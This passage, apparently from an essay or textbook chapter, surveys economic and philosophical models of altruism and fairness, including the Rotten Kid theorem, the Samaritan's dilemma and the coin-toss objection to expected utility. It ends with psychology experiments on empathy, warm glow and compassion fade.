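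Most practical problems do not meet Ray and Vohra's conditions. When Ben stays at home during Anna's harvest, she suffers because her crop rots, not because he is enjoying himself. In such cases, people can care a great deal about each other and still end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, gives payoffs that fit the following story. Anna and Ben have $20 each, and each can keep it or pass it to the other. If both pass it on, each ends up with $19. Anna's utility is a weighted average of the money they each receive:

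| Anna's weights (own money, Ben's money) | Both keep | Only Anna passes | Only Ben passes | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 19 |
| 0, 1 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 19 |
| 0.45, 0.55 | 20 | 22 | 18 | 19 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |

If Anna and Ben care only for each other, each prefers to pass the money on, whatever the other does. They both end up with 19, whereas two selfish people would have kept their money and had 20 each. Weights of 0.45 and 0.55, which Tilley uses, are enough to create the same dilemma. Too little concern can also be a problem. In the harvest game, Anna and Ben still face a prisoner's dilemma if both have a λ below 0.25.

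Equal weights prevent the dilemma because both people then maximise the same total. If defecting always raised that total, whoever did it, the total would rise when Anna defected and again when Ben joined her. Both defecting would then be better than both cooperating, so there would be no dilemma.

Sharing a goal does not guarantee that people reach it. In another of Tilley's examples, two people who make the same choice get $9 each. If their choices differ, the one who picked the first option gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Selfish people both pick the first option. People who weigh each other equally value matching at 9 and failing to match at 5, but don't care which option they match on. If they cannot talk beforehand, they may choose differently.

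### The Rotten Kid theorem

Anna's concern can also lead a selfish Ben to cooperate. Becker called his version of this result the Rotten Kid theorem. In *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, Bergstrom (2005) explains Becker's claim that if the head of a household gives money to all the other members, even the selfish ones do best by maximising the family's total income.

In the earlier example of Becker's model, Anna earned 100 and Ben 20, and she wanted him to have 24, a fifth of their combined income. Suppose Ben can spend 10 of his own money to raise Anna's income by 30. Their combined income would rise to 140 and his share to 28, so he does it for his own sake. If he could gain 2 by costing her 5, their combined income would fall to 117 and his share to 23.4, so he doesn't do it. Anna does not need to punish him or even know what he did. Friedman points out in *The Economics of Altruism* that she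 would adjust her gift in the same way if a third party or nature had caused the loss.

Friedman also explains the theorem's name with the example of a boy who would enjoy kicking his little sister. If the kick is worth $3 to him and does her $5 of harm, his parents will respond to how happy each child is in a way that leaves him worse off than if he hadn't kicked her.

The argument holds only if Anna keeps giving. If Ben could gain 10 by costing her 15, he would have 30, which is more than a fifth of the family's remaining 115. She would stop her gifts but could not take the extra money back, so he would end up better off. The argument also requires that his share grow with the family's income and that Anna decide on her gifts after he acts.

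Even then, the theorem can fail if Ben cares about anything besides money. *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 1989) showed that the theorem requires "transferable utility", which roughly means that people's actions may change how much good a unit of money does, but only by the same proportion for everyone in the family. Bergstrom's counterexample is a child who gets more out of money when he has leisure to enjoy it.

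Suppose Ben can quit his job, which pays 20, and that with more free time, 3 units of spending would do him as much good as 4 do now. If he quits, Anna wants him to have a quarter of their combined income instead of a fifth, because money then does him more good. Their combined income falls to 100, so she gives him 25, which does him as much good as 33.3 would if he worked. If he keeps his job, he ends up with only 24, so he quits, and Anna is left with 75. If he had worked and she had topped him up to 33.3, he would have been just as well off and she would have had 86.7. But Ben knows that once he has done the work, she will prefer to leave him with 24.

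### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan's 1975 essay on the Samaritan's dilemma described how a person who wants to help may encourage behaviour that makes her help necessary.

Suppose Anna's own welfare is 10 if she doesn't help Ben. Helping him lowers it by 2 if he works and by 6 if he doesn't, because he then needs more help. Ben cares only about his own welfare, and Anna has a λ of 0.8. Each cell lists her total utility first and his welfare second.

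| | Ben works | Ben does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Anna helps | 14.4, 8 | 11.2, 9 |
| Anna does not help | 14, 5 | 10.8, 1 |

Anna prefers to help whether or not Ben does. Ben knows this, so he stays at home and gets 9 instead of the 8 he would get by helping. If he had helped, Anna would have had 14.4 instead of 11.2, and the sum of their own welfares would have been 16 instead of 13.

With a slightly lower λ, Anna would get a better result. At 0.7, she would help Ben if he worked (13.6 for helping, 13.5 for not helping), but not if he stayed at home (10.3 for helping, 10.7 for not helping). Ben would then get 8 by working and 1 by staying at home, so he would work. Under an equal-weight rule, she helps him either way, so he stays at home, and the outcome is worse by the rule's own standard than if she had cared about him less. She would like Ben to *believe* that her λ is 0.7, much as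 Gauthier's agents benefit from a reputation for a disposition they might prefer not to act on.

The trap also depends on Ben's selfishness. If he gave Anna's own welfare a weight above 0.25, he would work even though he knew she would help him anyway.

### Protecting people who care

Anna could protect herself by making her concern for Ben depend on his concern for her. Jamison describes a model by the economist David Levine in which people's concern for others depends on how much those others care about them. If Anna matched a selfish Ben's concern exactly, she would give him nothing and he would work, leaving her with a welfare of 10 and him with 5. That would end the exploitation, but they would lose the better outcome in which he works and she helps. Two people who match each other's concern may also get stuck at zero, each waiting for the other to begin. They can avoid this by each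 offering a little more concern than they receive, so that each small increase leads to another.

Conditional concern, like a contract for mutual advantage, leaves out people who cannot return it, such as infants. A fairer rule would make help depend on what people do when they have a choice, such as whether Ben works when he is able to.

A binding rule can do this. If Anna could commit herself to helping Ben only when he worked, he would choose a welfare of 8 over 1. But he has little reason to believe such a threat from someone with a λ of 0.8, because she would still prefer to help him once he had stayed at home. She could instead put the money in a trust that can only be used to top up his wages. Going by Anna's total utility, this rule is better on average than always helping, unless the chance that Ben is too ill to work is above 8/9. But if he falls ill, the rule leaves him with a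 welfare of 1 instead of 9 through no fault of his own, so anyone who gives extra weight to suffering should be much less willing to accept it. An exception for illness would help if the trustees can tell when he is pretending.

Anna can also keep giving Ben's welfare a weight of 0.8 while considering how her help will affect what he does later. Refusing him for one month lowers her total utility by 0.4, from 11.2 to 10.8, but each later month in which he works and she helps raises it by 3.2. Refusing once is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-eight chance of bringing about at least one such month.

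This is more humane than caring less, but it is easy to abuse. Anna saves 6 units of her own welfare each time she refuses, which gives her a motive to believe that refusing is good for Ben. The argument also applies only to people whose need depends on what they expect from her. It doesn't apply to the man on the platform, whose illness had nothing to do with expecting a painkiller from a stranger. Even with Ben, she may not have to refuse, because she could instead pay his fare to work, which would help him only if he went.

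## Fairness to each person when outcomes are uncertain

When Anna asked whether refusing Ben for a month was worthwhile, she multiplied what she hoped to gain by the chance of getting it. By this method, a 50% chance of a benefit is worth half as much as the benefit itself. Many people think the method leaves something out when two people want something only one can have, because the person who decides may owe each of them a chance.

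### One treat and two children

The economist Peter Diamond raised this problem in 1967 as an objection to Harsanyi's case for adding up people's utilities. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, discussed it using the example of a mother with one indivisible treat for her daughter and son. The treat is worth 1 to whichever child gets it, and the other child gets 0. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, does the same calculation for two patients who need one kidney.

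| | Daughter gets it | Son gets it | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter's expected utility | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Son's expected utility | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the mother maximises this sum, she has no reason to prefer any of the three options. But she would rather toss the coin, and most parents would probably agree. Segal finds the same thought in a play by Euripides. Agamemnon plans to sacrifice his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail to Troy, and his wife Clytemnestra tells him he should have asked the Greeks to draw lots to decide whose daughter would die. A girl would still have died, but Clytemnestra thinks the draw would have been just.

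Part of the appeal of tossing a coin is practical. It protects the mother from a charge of favouritism and spares a hospital from ranking patients by age, family or contribution to society, which Segal thinks nobody knows how to do. An expected-utility calculation can include these benefits because they are effects of the toss. Diamond's objection concerns the appeal that remains without them. The mother may think the toss is fairer even if her children are too young to know how she decided.

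### How the toss violates independence

By the independence axiom, mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which one is preferred. The mother's preference violates it in a few steps:

1. She is indifferent between "daughter gets it" and "son gets it".
2. Mix each of these with "son gets it", at even odds.
3. The first mixture is the coin toss. The second gives the treat to the son whichever way the coin lands, so it is the same as giving it to him outright.
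4. By independence, she must be indifferent between the two mixtures, and so between the toss and giving the treat to her son.

The mother strictly prefers the toss, so she violates the axiom. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, describe the conflict using a weaker principle, State Dominance, under which two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the coin lands. Heads gives the treat to one child and tails gives it to the other, and she considers those outcomes equally good, so State Dominance also implies that the toss cannot be better.

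Her preference is also more than a tie-breaker. Suppose her daughter would get 1.1 units of enjoyment from the treat and her son 1. The coin toss then has an expected total of 1.05, compared with 1.1 if she simply gives the treat to her daughter. A mother who still tosses the coin gives up 0.05 of expected enjoyment for the sake of fairness.

The same conflict arises when the person choosing also stands to gain. Suppose Anna would rather take 8 and leave Ben 5 than have 7 each. Now suppose a coin toss comes first. On heads, she gets 1,000 and Ben gets nothing, and on tails they get the split she chose in advance. She might now choose 7 each, to make up for the risk that Ben ends up with nothing. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, use these figures to illustrate *ex ante* fairness, or fairness judged before anyone knows the result. They point out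 that such preferences violate independence, because heads brings the same result whichever split Anna chooses.

### Judging prospects or judging results

The mother could try to express her concern with a formula that gives extra weight to whichever child has less, like the square roots used for the priority view. The result depends on when she takes the square roots. If she judges each child's *prospects*, she takes the square root of each child's expected welfare and then adds. The toss scores √½ + √½ ≈ 1.41, and giving the treat to either child scores √1 + √0 = 1. If she judges *results*, she takes the square roots of what the children end up with and then adds. The toss then scores 1 whether it lands heads or tails, the same as giving the treat directly to either child.

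Suppose she could also buy two small treats worth 0.49 each.

| Option | Judged by prospects | Judged by results |
|---|---|---|
| Treat to either child outright | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss for the treat | 1.41 | 1 |
| A small treat for each | 1.40 | 1.40 |

She tosses the coin if she judges equality by the children's prospects, even though one child is certain to get nothing. If she judges it by results, she buys the small treats, which violates the Pareto principle for gambles because each child has a higher expected welfare from the toss (0.5 against 0.49). Harsanyi derived his weighted sum from this principle and independence, and each way of caring about equality violates one of them.

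Looking only at prospects also ignores whether people win and lose together. Suppose a second toss gives both children a treat on heads and neither on tails. Each child has a half chance of a treat, as in the toss for one treat, so a mother who looks only at prospects must be indifferent between the tosses. Many people would prefer the second, because neither child has to watch the other enjoy a treat. Fudenberg and Levine use this preference to define *ex post* fairness, or fairness in how things turn out. Adding the square roots of the children's results does not capture the preference either, since both tosses score 1 on average. The mother could capture it by subtracting half the gap between the children's results from their total. The second toss would then score 1 on average, and the toss for one treat 0.5.

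### An impossibility result

Fudenberg and Levine prove that anyone who cares about equal results must violate at least one of two conditions that look harmless. Suppose Anna and Ben can each get 1 or 0, depending on a fair coin, and Anna would rather they won or lost together. The first condition is that she does not care which result goes with heads and which with tails. The second is that her choice between gambles for herself does not depend on how they line up with Ben's luck, so if she prefers one gamble when Ben wins on heads, she still prefers it when he wins on tails.

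If Ben wins on heads, Anna wants to win on heads too, because they will then win or lose together. By the second condition, she must still want to win on heads if Ben wins on tails. Exactly one of them would then win, and she would prefer that to winning or losing together. Since she does not care which face of the coin is which, this contradicts her first preference.

Anna can therefore be consistent and care about equal results only if she considers Ben's gamble before choosing her own. This is a small problem for someone who cares about him, but a bigger one for economists, who like to describe a person's attitude to her own risks without describing everyone else's. The theorem still allows her to care about both prospects and results, as Fudenberg and Levine show with a formula that combines the two.

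### Saito's two brothers

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, developed a theory of such mixtures. He imagines a football fan who finds one ticket to the Super Bowl and has to decide whether to go secretly or tell his brother, who is just as keen, and toss a coin. The toss would give them equal prospects, but if he lost it, he would envy his brother. In Saito's model, the value of a gamble is

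θ × (value of the expected shares) + (1 − θ) × (expected value of the final shares)

where θ, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much the person cares about equal prospects as opposed to equal results. (Saito writes it as δ.) For the value of a set of shares, he uses a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. It starts with the person's own share and subtracts something for being behind and something, usually less, for being ahead.

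Suppose the finder subtracts 1 for each unit by which he is behind his brother and 0.6 for each unit by which he is ahead, the values Fehr and Schmidt assumed for 30% of people. Keeping the ticket is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to him. A toss gives each brother an expected share of a half, which is worth 0.5 to the finder. The final shares are worth 0.4 if he wins and −1 if he loses, or −0.3 on average. At a θ of 0.9, the toss is worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.42, so he tosses. At 0.8, it is worth 0.34, so he keeps the ticket and feels guilty. He switches at 0.875. If he subtracted 2 for being behind, he would switch at about 0.92, because losing is worse for a more envious man.

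A person in Saito's model violates independence whenever θ is above 0 and he dislikes inequality. Saito cites an experiment by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni in which 60 people could take one euro, give it to the Red Cross or let an even lottery decide. A quarter chose the lottery. This fits Saito's model, but someone who valued the two uses of the euro equally could also have chosen the lottery without violating independence. Charging a small fee for the lottery would test the model better, because an indifferent person would not pay it.

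A decision rule can give up independence and still keep some consistency. According to Segal, he and Larry Epstein replaced the axiom with two others. The first is weaker than independence: if two policies are equally good, a lottery that favours the first by 70 to 30 is as good as one that favours the second by the same odds. The second contradicts independence, as the mother's preference does: if two policies are equally good overall but somebody prefers one of them, an even lottery between them is better than either. With the Pareto principle and some standard conditions, these axioms lead to formulas that can include products of people's expected utilities. For example, the mother could add the product of her children's expected utilities to the sum. Giving the treat to either child then scores 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, and the toss scores 1 + ½ × ½ = 1.25.

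### Harsanyi's reply and Broome's

Harsanyi was not persuaded that lotteries are fair. According to Segal, he replied that a lottery does not produce equality, because one person still gets the good and the other gets nothing. He also denied that tossing a coin makes the choice easier for the decision-maker, since nobody is forced to follow the result.

The first reply is correct about results, but the losing child's complaint is different in the two cases. If a mother picks her daughter without a toss, her son can ask why she did not pick him, and if the children's claims are equal, she has no good answer. After a toss, she can tell him that he had the same chance as his sister. The second reply is a fair warning to people who want a coin to make a decision for them. But a mother who ignores the toss when her son wins has not given him an equal chance, so the reply does not show that a toss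 she follows is unfair.

The philosopher John Broome proposed a way to accept the mother's preference without giving up expected utility. If unfair treatment matters, the description of the outcome should include it, as it included lying to Ben in Anna's case. "Daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" and "daughter gets the treat because her mother picked her" are then separate outcomes. If a child passed over without a toss loses 0.2, giving the treat to either child outright totals 0.8, while the toss still totals 1. The mother can then prefer the toss without violating independence, because the toss is not a mixture of the two outcomes she could bring about by picking a child.

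This does not make expected-utility theory empty as long as there are limits on which differences count. A mother can reasonably care about fairness, but not about the colour of the coin. However, the theory usually requires an agent to rank every lottery over her outcomes, including an even lottery between "daughter gets it and son had no chance" and "son gets it and daughter had no chance". Both children have a chance in that lottery, which contradicts the descriptions of its outcomes. A defender can sensibly reply that the mother needs to rank only the lotteries she could face, but the standard proofs that preferences can be represented by utilities rely on her ranking all of them.

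Harsanyi's sum can include the loss of 0.2 only if that loss lowers somebody's utility. If the boy never finds out how his mother decided and is no worse off for it, the unfairness affects her ranking but neither child's utility, so her ranking no longer follows the sum of their utilities.

Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that chances themselves have value, and that the first part of a chance is worth more than the rest. A half chance of the treat might be worth 0.6 to each child instead of 0.5, so the toss would be worth 1.2 in total. They leave open whether a theorist should then reject State Dominance or include chances in the description of outcomes.

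### Should she toss again?

Another objection concerns what the mother does after the toss. Suppose the coin lands on heads, so her daughter is due to get the treat. The mother still prefers tossing the coin to giving her daughter the treat outright, so she tosses again. The same reasoning applies after every toss.

If each toss uses up some of the treat's value, repeated tossing can waste most of it. A mother who adds the square roots of each child's expected welfare would give up as much as half the treat's value for one toss. If each toss used up a tenth of what was left, only about 35% would remain after ten tosses, and neither child would have had any of it.

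*Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's reply to objections of this kind. He argued that they rely on an extra assumption that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The economist Peter Hammond called this assumption consequentialism, a narrower sense of the word than the moral theory. Machina considered it a version of the same principle the mother rejects, applied over time. She did not think she could judge what happens on heads apart from what would have happened on tails, so she need not ignore tails once the coin has landed. Her son has already borne an even risk of losing, and that remains a reason to give his sister the treat.

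Bradley and Stefánsson explain that the mother would treat her children unequally if she tossed again only when her daughter won. Her daughter's chance of getting the treat would be ½ × ½ = ¼, and her son's would be ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. This does not rule out a second toss that she would have made whichever child won, since each child's chance would still be one half. But such a toss would gain nothing, because the first one was already fair. They think their explanation is compatible with another, which is that once the coin lands on heads, the treat belongs to the daughter and her brother has no further claim to it.

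They then consider a harder case with three people. You can give Rose a good worth 1 to her, or toss a coin to decide whether Beth or George gets it, in which case it will be worth slightly less, say 0.95. Someone who cares about spreading chances may prefer the toss. (A draw among all three would spread them further, but is not an option.) But after the coin has landed, you could still give the good to Rose and gain 0.05. If you expect to do that, the toss is pointless, and you may as well give the good to Rose at the start.

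Bradley and Stefánsson answer that you should give it to Beth. The toss benefited Beth and George by giving each a chance, and going back on it would destroy that benefit. You can foresee having this reason to keep to the plan, so you can make it without fooling yourself. The constrained maximiser, by contrast, had to keep an agreement after she had already got everything she wanted from it.

Their answer depends on the claim that a chance benefits someone even when they lose. This is hard to believe as a claim about welfare. A patient who loses a draw for a drug dies as soon as one the doctor passed over without a draw, though he may have had some hope in the meantime. The claim is more plausible if it is about how the doctor treated him, and this reading is enough to explain why she should not give the drug to anyone but the winner after the draw.

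Caring about chances also affects what a person should want to know. The mother has to decide which child gets heads before she learns how the coin landed, so if someone offers to tell her first, she should refuse. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that learning the result early would prevent her from using the coin to give both children a chance, and that she has nothing against information as such. Her refusal looks irrational if information is useful only for getting better outcomes. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues more generally that if a person values prospects in their own right, we cannot show from her outcomes alone that violating expected utility leaves her badly off by her own standards, as critics claim it does.

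### What the example refutes

If outcomes include only who ends up with the treat, the mother's preference is reasonable and expected utility cannot represent it. This is a serious objection to an impartial observer who counts only final welfare, because such an observer would see no reason to toss the coin. It does not refute expected utility as a general theory of consistent choice, because under that theory the agent decides what matters. But once the mother counts a fair chance as part of the outcome, her belief that fairness is valuable explains why she tosses the coin, and expected utility only represents that belief.

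Bradley and Stefánsson claim only that a rational person may prefer the toss, not that everyone must. The toss here is between two people with equal claims, so one can prefer it without agreeing with Taurek, who would give one person the same chance as five.

In most real choices, the claims are not exactly equal, and someone has to decide how much welfare to give up for a fair chance. Suppose one kidney would give the first patient 10 more years of life and the second 9. A coin toss would give up half a year on average compared with giving the kidney to the first patient, so it is justified if its fairness is worth one year. If the second patient would gain only 4 years, the toss would give up 3 years on average, and a doctor who still values fairness at one year should give the kidney to the first. She can do this calculation with expected utility, but she has to decide for herself how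 many years fairness is worth, if any.

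## What human compassion responds to in experiments

Dora and Anna both gave Ben the dose while they were at home, and their different motives showed only when they had a chance to leave. Psychologists have run much the same test on real people.

### Leaving Elaine to her shocks

In 1981, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues had 44 women watch a student called Elaine receive what looked like electric shocks. Elaine was an actress on videotape. After two of the ten trials she was clearly suffering, and the experimenter asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place. Half the women could go home if they refused, while the other half would have to keep watching. Batson also led half of each group to believe that Elaine's values and interests were like their own, which he expected to increase their concern for her.

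| Share who offered to take the shocks | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different from the observer | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar to the observer | 91% | 82% |

Someone who helps only to relieve her own discomfort should leave when leaving is easy. Most of the women who thought Elaine was unlike them left when it was easy. Those who thought she was like them offered to help about as often whether leaving was easy or hard. Each group had only 11 women, so one woman's choice could change her group's rate of helping by nine percentage points. But a second experiment, which varied the women's feelings in another way, produced a similar pattern.

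Going home might not have ended a woman's discomfort if she expected to feel guilty later. Batson and others therefore tested further selfish motives, such as avoiding guilt, shame or disapproval, and reported evidence against each. In one of these experiments, from 1986, Jim Fultz and colleagues asked students to help a lonely stranger and led some to believe that nobody would know what they decided.

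In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation or concern about social evaluation?*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) repeated that experiment with 280 students after registering their plans. Neither secrecy nor instructions to imagine the stranger's feelings significantly changed how much people helped. Students who reported more empathy did help more, which fits Batson's theory. But the experimenters had not caused that difference in empathy, so generally kind people may simply be more likely both to feel empathy and to help.

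### Helping someone who feels like part of oneself

In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues objected that Batson's group had ruled out selfish motives one at a time, in different situations, so sadness might explain helping in one setting and guilt in another. They also proposed that when we feel close to someone, or imagine their point of view, we may come to see part of ourselves in them, so helping them is partly helping ourselves.

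In the first of three studies, 90 students each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and then imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose how much help they would give, from nothing to a rent-free home. They also rated their compassion for the person and their "oneness" with them. To rate oneness, they chose among pairs of overlapping circles and said how far the word "we" described the relationship. Compassion predicted help until the researchers took oneness into account. Oneness then explained 30% of the variation in help that the other measures could not, and compassion less than half of 1%. Two more studies, with 74 and 263 students, showed the same pattern for needs as different as making a phone call and housing two orphans.

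All three studies measured what students said they would do. The researchers varied how close two people were, and the circles and the word "we" partly measure that closeness, so it is not surprising that these measures predict help better than a momentary feeling does.

Closeness alone also does not show that helping is selfish. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophia saves money at 30 for herself at 70, and she is acting in her own interest because she will be that old woman. But a man who feels at one with his brother does not believe he *is* his brother, and Cialdini and colleagues agree that people do not confuse their bodies or circumstances with someone else's. The philosopher Joshua May argues that the theory therefore fails on conceptual grounds, whatever the experiments show. Cialdini and colleagues also appeal to the genes relatives share, but as with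 Hamilton's rule, these could explain why people care about their relatives without making that concern selfish.

Batson's group responded with two experiments that corrected what it saw as flaws in Cialdini's method, and again found that empathy played a part in helping. According to the encyclopedia, a preregistered online study of 680 people also clearly supported the link between empathy and helping. That is good evidence of a link but weaker evidence about motive, since someone who believes that God is watching may help to avoid punishment even when promised secrecy.

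People may also help for reasons that are neither selfish nor altruistic. They may be upholding a principle, as in Sen's commitment, following a custom, or acting out of habit because others have rewarded them for helping. None of Batson's experiments tested these possibilities, but studies of toddlers offer some indirect evidence. At 18 months, toddlers will stop playing with a new toy and cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, even with no reward and no parent present. They are probably too young to be managing their reputations, but their parents may have praised them for helping before.

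Together, the experiments are evidence against Hobbes's claim that people give only for their own good, but they don't quite refute it. They also make it plausible that another person's suffering can move someone directly, which Schopenhauer thought only metaphysics could explain.

### Warm glow

A person may also give because she enjoys being the one who gives, a pleasure the economist James Andreoni called "warm glow". In his model, a giver's utility can depend on what she keeps, the total a cause receives and the size of her own gift. A pure altruist cares only about what she keeps and the total, while someone who gives purely for the glow cares only about what she keeps and the size of her gift.

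Taxes can separate these motives. In Becker's model, a tax that moved 4 from Anna to Ben replaced her gift. Suppose she plans to give 10 to a clinic, and a tax moves 4 from her to the clinic. She would cut her gift to 6 if she were a pure altruist, but perhaps only to 7 if she also enjoyed giving. In the second case, the tax of 4 would reduce her gift by 3, so it would have "crowded out" 75%.

Andreoni's own laboratory test in 1993 found crowding out of about 71% in a game where students contributed to a shared fund. In 1998, Gary Bolton and Elena Katok found 74% when people divided money with a stranger. These figures suggest mixed motives, but the amount of crowding out depends on how the experimenter presents the transfer. Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston (2005) found almost complete crowding out when they told students that a tax had moved money from them to a charity,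 and almost none when the students simply started with less and the charity with more.

Crumpler and Grossman (2008) tried to remove the altruistic motive for giving. Students could give part of $10 to a charity, but each gift reduced the experimenters' donation by the same amount, so the charity would get no more. About 57% gave something anyway, and the average gift was about a fifth of the money. Some may have misunderstood the rules or done what they thought the experimenters wanted. In a later experiment by Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), gifts bought books for a child whose home had burned. Crowding out fell as others gave more, as Andreoni's model predicts. But warm glow was weak, and concern for what the child received explained most of the giving.

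Butler argues that enjoying giving does not make a person selfish. The giver's motive may still matter to the recipients, because someone who gives only for the warm glow has no reason to check whether her money helps them.

### Weights that depend on who is ahead

If concern for others behaves like a weight, people's choices should at least be consistent, and they should give more when each dollar they give up brings the other person more money. Andreoni and John Miller (2002) asked 176 students to divide tokens that were often worth more to one person than to the other. Nearly all chose consistently enough for some utility function to fit. About 23% kept everything, 14% made the two payments equal, and 6% gave the tokens to whoever would get more money from them, which is the equal-weight rule applied to cash. The rest followed one of these patterns closely but not exactly.

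A single λ is still too simple, because people's concern depends on who has more. Fehr and Schmidt's model, which Saito applied to the two brothers, can be written as

utility = own money − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead)

We can write Fehr and Schmidt's model as a weighted sum. Someone who is ahead gives her own money a weight of 1 − β and the other person's a weight of β, so her λ is β/(1 − β). When she is behind, the weights are 1 + α and −α, so her λ is −α/(1 + α). With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, which Fehr and Schmidt assumed for 30% of people, λ is 1/3 when she is ahead and −1/3 when she is behind. She would accept a loss of 1 to give a poorer person more than 3, or to take more than 3 from a richer one. The model explains why people reject low offers in bargaining experiments. If someone offers her a share of 10 and both get nothing if she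 refuses, she turns down anything below 2.5.

As Clavien and Chapuisat note, different utility functions can produce the same behaviour, so an experiment has to offer a choice for which they predict different results. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) used several such choices. In one, a person could take 400 for herself and leave 400 for a stranger, or take 375 and leave 750. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that she will always choose the first, since the second costs her money and leaves her with less than the stranger. About half of the 80 people offered this choice took the second.

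In their own model, Charness and Rabin give the other person's money a weight of ρ when one is ahead and σ when one is behind, and give the rest to one's own money. Across all their games, they estimated ρ at about 0.42 and σ at about 0. That makes λ about 0.7 towards someone who has less and close to zero towards someone who has more. The weight on the other person's money also fell by about 0.11 if that person had behaved badly, which is similar to Aristotle's view that we pity people less when they deserve their troubles.

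People differ widely around averages like these. Adrian Bruhin, Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) fitted a similar model to the choices of 174 Swiss students and found three groups. About 40% were strongly altruistic and 50% moderately so, and both groups cared more about people who had less than they did. The other 10% disliked having less than the other person so much that they would pay to reduce that person's money.

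Some giving cannot be explained by any weight on the other person's money. In 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes gave 40 people $10 to divide with a stranger. Before delivering the money, they offered each person $9 to leave. The stranger would then get nothing and never hear of the game. Eleven accepted. A selfish person would rather keep the $10, and anyone who cared even slightly about the stranger would rather keep $9 and hand over $1. Those who left probably wanted to avoid disappointing the stranger, or being someone who gives nothing when asked.

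These experiments describe how students divide small sums with strangers who are not in pain. They measure money rather than welfare, and they don't show how much the students *ought* to give. If a survey found that most people's λ for strangers was 0.1, the sister who kept the dose would be typical, but that would not make her right.

### What observers expect of empathy

Evolutionary psychologists call the sympathy coefficient a *welfare-tradeoff ratio*. They estimate it by asking people to choose between amounts of money for themselves and amounts for someone else. If Anna would give up 40 so that Ben could have 50, but would not give up 45, her ratio for him lies between 0.8 and 0.9.

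Edgeworth's guess that the fraction shrinks with social distance has some support. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin (2006) asked 310 students to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, ranked by closeness, and say how much money they would forgo for people at different places on it. Typical answers fitted a weight of roughly 1/(1 + 0.05*N*) for the person in place *N*. The weight is about 0.95 for the closest person, 0.67 for the tenth and 0.17 for the hundredth. The money was imaginary, and real gifts might be smaller.

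Horner, Quillien and Moore, in *Exploring the Intuitive Theory of Empathy* (2025), asked whether ordinary people think of empathy as such a weight. They hypothesized that people expect a helper to decide by a weighted sum, as Anna does, and expect empathy to raise λ. In their stories, John was in trouble and his friend Bob could help, for instance by donating $20 towards John's vet bills or taking time off work to look after John's injured dog. Fifty people rated the costs and benefits of each act and how likely Bob was to feel empathy, and another hundred judged how likely he was to help.

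People thought Bob was more likely to help if he felt empathy, especially when helping required a large sacrifice. The size of the benefit did not affect their predictions overall, which a weighted sum does not explain. But it mattered slightly more when they knew Bob felt empathy, as it should if empathy raises λ.

Observers were worse at reasoning in the other direction, from what Bob did to what he felt. Horner and colleagues compared their judgements with Bayes' rule, which gives how much an act should change one's belief about its cause. A model that left out the act, and used only how much empathy people expected in that situation, fitted the judgements better than the full rule. This was a demanding test, since observers only saw stories in which Bob helped. Caution about inferring empathy from help may also be sensible, because Dora's gift looked the same as Anna's.

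### Sheri's place in the queue

Compassion for one person can conflict with fairness to others. In one experiment in Batson and colleagues (1995), *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, students heard an interview with Sheri, a terminally ill child waiting for help from a charity. They could ask the charity to move her up its list, which would make other children wait longer. Almost three-quarters of the students who had imagined how she felt moved her up, compared with a third of those told to stay objective.

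The difference is large, but the experiment had only about 60 participants and does not appear to have had a direct replication. Later work also changes how the result should be interpreted. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and co-authors, 2020), a meta-analysis combining the results of many experiments, compared both kinds of instruction with no instructions. Asking people to stay objective reduced their concern, but asking them to imagine the other person's feelings did not significantly increase it. A further study of 303 students found no increase in concern even when the people they read about had only minor troubles. *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets, 2025) reports in its title the same pattern for short online exercises.

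So most people who hear Sheri may already feel for her, and the third of participants who moved her up the waiting list under objective instructions may show how often people do this when they try to hold that feeling back. If so, a charity that wants fair decisions should not expect its staff to be impartial without effort.

Feeling more empathy does not always change what people do. In an experiment with 474 people, each could split €10 evenly with a stranger or keep €8 of it. Imagining the stranger's point of view increased their empathy but did not change how they divided the money. Perhaps empathy matters more when the other person has a clear need, as Sheri did and the stranger did not.

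### One child or eight

If Anna gives each of several strangers a weight of 0.1, eight of them together should move her as much as one person with a weight of 0.8. People's concern does not seem to add up this way. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues in the early 1990s, people said they would pay an average of about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

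*Compassion fade* is the claim that people feel and give less as the number of victims rises. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov (2005) found that people gave more towards treating one identified child than towards treating a group of eight, although both cases required the same total sum. Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues (2014) reported that people felt and gave less even for two children than for one.

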